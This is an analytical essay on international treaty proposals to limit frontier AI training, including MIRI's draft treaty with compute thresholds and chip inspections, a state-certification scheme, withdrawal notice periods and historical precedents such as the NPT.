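MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest treaty design in November 2025. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and add other states later. An executive council of those two countries would run it, and a technical body under the council would track chips and check how their owners use them.

Members could train models freely up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. They could not train models above 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further by more than 10²³ operations.

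To enforce these limits, each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, put it in a declared site and open the site to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower H100 speed assumed in earlier examples, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the council could limit how many chips the factories make.

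Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outside states, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. The draft defines "advanced" as made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. The coalition could therefore threaten a haven's whole economy as well as its AI companies.

Article VIII would forbid members to assist banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips. The text binds states, which would then have to bind their citizens. MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations", so a researcher who joined a banned project in a haven would risk arrest. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three countries would have to stop their part of the work. The pirate radio laws worked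 much the same way. But because the duty covers only research, an engineer who went abroad to run a huge training job with well-known methods might not breach it, unless their own country had passed a stricter law.

In return, members could own large clusters under supervision and use the coalition's data centres for socially useful work. Under MIRI's notes, however, outside states could go on renting the coalition's monitored chips over the internet, which weakens this reward. Unless the coalition later uses its option to ban renting, a state could stay outside, keep its freedom to do research, and still rent chips for most commercial purposes.

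If any state appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members could respond with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, members could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. MIRI's *Summary* explains that a member would not have to take part in enforcement against outside states, but could not obstruct reasonable measures by others.

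### Whether it could work without everyone

MIRI accepts that a single reckless project anywhere could defeat the agreement, but argues that a coalition could prevent one without every state joining. An outside state that cannot buy or make chips in bulk could not finish a large training run in a reasonable time, and the chips it already had would wear out. It could not use the coalition's chips either, because inspectors would be watching them. Most countries with many chips also depend on trade with the United States or China, which gives them a strong reason to join.

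The argument is sound for the supply of new chips but weaker for old chips, which the engineering evidence suggests could stay useful to a haven for years.

MIRI concedes that outsiders could improve algorithms until small clusters became dangerous, though it thinks a state with few chips would need many years. Its draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in less than six years algorithms would be good enough for 16 H100s to achieve in a two-year run what now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Even inside the coalition, nobody would have to declare so few chips. Researchers without large clusters for experiments would probably make slower progress, but this rough calculation shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training.

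Researchers who emigrate would speed up AI development in states outside the treaty. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could keep track of a group that small. The draft treaty provides for interviews with former AI researchers and checks on where they work, and MIRI also proposes funding their move into safer research. An international centre did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. But a haven could gain a lot from a few recruits, and could offer them more money than a research grant would.

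Members might also cheat by moving secret work to an outside state. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, is unsure about one with 1,000, and expects them to have difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s would break the 10²⁴ limit in a month. But a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take them 40 years, or four years with 10,000 H100s. Hiding chips is therefore a slow way to train a much larger model, unless algorithms improve.

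Proving that a member has cheated could be harder than finding its chips. The council must agree unanimously to any short-notice inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a council of 15 states approve inspections by majority vote. That removes the veto but gives the two leading powers less control, and so less reason to sign.

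Companies in outside states would not bear the costs of compliance, so they could undercut companies that did. The owners of the complying companies would then lobby their governments against joining. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from outside states. The ban would protect complying companies in the coalition's own markets, but they could still lose customers elsewhere.

The coalition would grow as its founders persuaded other states to join, and the theory of tax havens suggests that the last holdouts would demand the most in return for joining. Small states might also hesitate because monitoring is expensive. MIRI expects the founders to pay for most of it in the early years.

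### Handing over the lead

Leaders of AI companies object that if careful states stop and others do not, the least careful developers will build the most powerful systems. The earlier warnings from Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei, rest on this fear. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured a slower pace but voiced concern about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

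MIRI agrees with these critics about a country that halts alone, estimating that a US-only halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. The draft is meant to answer this objection by including China from the start.

MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the costs of the agreement, but this may overstate the cost. The limit would also bind Chinese developers, so they could not lawfully train models as good as the best American ones. If both countries stopped adding chips, the United States would still have about seven times as much AI compute as China. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but would lose its current lead only if China cheated, or withdrew and then caught up. This will not reassure American critics who expect China to cheat, and whether they are right depends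 on how well the inspections work.

MIRI expects that without global enforcement, a halt by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Denying chips to outside states might extend that period. The draft treaty's last resort is to destroy the chips those states already have.

### The risk of war

Article XII lets any member use force against a state, even one that has not signed the treaty, if the member has credible evidence that the state is building superintelligence or is about to, and if milder measures have failed or there is no time for them. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that a training run counts as one, however dangerous the resulting model might be.

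MIRI replies that governments frightened enough of superintelligence might attack such projects anyway, and that the agreement gives them inspections and sanctions to try first. Under the draft, a member could attack only what was needed to stop the project, could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI adds that an open threat should deter states from starting such projects.

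These limits would do little to restrain an outside state that came under attack. It would have made no promise not to retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons or an ally that has them. The council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members could also attack by mistake, because an outside state could refuse to let inspectors in. According to MIRI's notes, inspectors probably need access to the chips to tell training from ordinary use.

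A threatened state might also speed up its AI development. MIRI concedes that a government could "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before anyone stopped it. Other states might then abandon the agreement and race as well.

The draft cites action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Neither attack ended the dispute, and Iran was at war again by March 2026, when its drones hit the Amazon data centres mentioned earlier. A haven under attack could likewise strike the coalition's data centres, which are large and hard to defend.

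The danger depends heavily on which states stay outside. After a US-only halt, the main target would be China, and threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would be a bluff or extremely reckless. A coalition that included China would mostly face weaker states, though Russia, India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons. The EU alone would have no realistic military option against the United States or China.

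### Certifying states instead of companies

A milder design relies on trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole states. To earn a certificate, a state would need adequate rules on AI and a regulator able to enforce them. It might, for example, have to license any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for MIRI's ban, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

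The proposal combines methods from three industries. In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits states but leaves punishment to the governments that inspect ships in their ports. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force checks whether countries enforce their laws against money laundering, and publishes lists of those that do not. These bodies impose no penalties themselves, but they tell governments and companies which countries to be wary of, and those countries lose business as a result.

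Treaties often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that each member hopes another will take on. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified haven would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. But the same condition could also make the system collapse. If a few key markets left, the remaining members would have to choose between cutting off trade with them and dropping the bans.

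Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to succeed. However, governments may be more willing to add such provisions to treaties they already care about, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are.

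The scheme's larger gap is that it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues left out military projects because they expected them to progress slowly and because private companies were doing most of the leading work. National laws have the same gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across the jurisdictions it studied. Governments also often leave their military rules unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. A government could shelter a company's banned project by taking it over and calling it a defence programme, without losing its own certificate.

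Researchers have continued to discuss the idea, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it. But in July 2026 Finke said efforts towards an international agreement were still at a very early stage. The United States has come closest to the export half of the scheme, though under rules it sets itself. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have rewarded countries that adopted American chip controls, and the data centre bill in the Senate would in effect make the US government the certifier.

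A single market could adopt the import restrictions by itself, but if the EU did so, it would have to decide whether to refuse American AI products. The export restrictions require the cooperation of the states that make chips, including China, which could otherwise supply uncertified states itself.

### How much notice a departing state should give

Most treaties let a member withdraw after a period of notice. Finke argues that four months' notice would be right for a treaty limiting AI training, and bases the figure on how fast an outside state could build a data centre.

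In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China have signed the treaty. An outside state that had been far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and has just begun to build a site for them. The fastest large AI site so far took about four months to build. If the treaty required four months' notice to withdraw, a member that noticed the construction on its first day and gave notice at once would be free to train beyond the limit when the site opened. If it required 12 months' notice, the member might have to wait another eight months while the outsider trained. Finke notes that 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

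The calculation depends on early detection. If a member took two months to notice the building work, the member would be two months late. But most large sites take far longer to build, so four months is a cautious choice. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in outsiders' compute. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

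The reasoning does not apply to a limit as low as MIRI's, because Finke assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes a very large new data centre. An outside state with 10,000 H100s in an existing building could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and no notice period is short enough to protect members from that.

MIRI proposes 12 months, because it is more worried about the state that leaves. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chip-making machines. Afterwards, it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider. A government that wanted to leave to catch up with a rival would have little reason to comply. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but does not include them in the draft.

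A long notice period for withdrawal, or no right to withdraw, may also drive members to cheat. Finke argues that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to break the agreement, and that governments' views of AI may change quickly. With a short period, however, every member knows that the others could be racing again within four months. Whether a short period is better therefore depends on whether the main danger is a fast-growing outsider or a member that wants to leave. If the coalition controls chips, outsiders would struggle to grow quickly, which favours the longer period.

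### How similar provisions have fared

MIRI attaches precedents to every article of its draft, and warns that they show only that states can agree to such measures, not that the measures work. Some did work, at least for a time:

| Provision | Closest precedent | Did it work? | What differs for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits on training | Limits on warship size in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | For about 14 years, though several members cheated and Japan then left | Better algorithms get more from the same number of operations, whereas a ship's size is easy to measure |
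| Declared and inspected chip clusters | Inspection of nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Mostly at declared sites, while national intelligence helped expose secret work in Iran and North Korea | Chips are ordinary commercial goods, already spread over many sites |
| No chips for outside states | American chip controls on China | Partly, since renting and smuggling supplied about half of China's AI compute | China would be a member, and factories could make fewer chips |
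| No help for banned research abroad | The pirate radio laws of the 1960s | Most stations closed, but Radio Caroline carried on | Research needs fewer deliveries than a ship, and knowledge leaves with the researcher |
| Supervised compute for members | The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology | It helped attract 191 members, but some are believed to have used the system to learn secrets | The coalition can cut off rented chips, but cannot take back a reactor so easily |
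| Import bans and certification of states | Port inspections of ships under any flag | Yes for ships that need those ports, but not for tankers that avoid them | A project that a government funds and uses itself needs no foreign customers |
| Disabling hardware by force | Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme | They did damage, but the conflict continued | Copies of a model survive the loss of a data centre |
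| Withdrawal after notice | North Korea's departure from the NPT in 2003 | No, since it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions | A departing state would first have to surrender its chips |

Taiwan's arrangement for following nuclear rules from outside the NPT may be the most useful precedent for a coalition that needs Taiwanese chip factories. China does not accept Taiwan as a state, so the two could hardly sign the same treaty as equals. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspection agency. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

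The NPT also shows how much a treaty's success depends on its goal. MIRI hopes an AI treaty will have at least as much adherence as the NPT, which many people credit with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four exceptions in half a century would be an excellent record for an agreement meant only to delay dangerous AI, but not for one meant to prevent superintelligence altogether.
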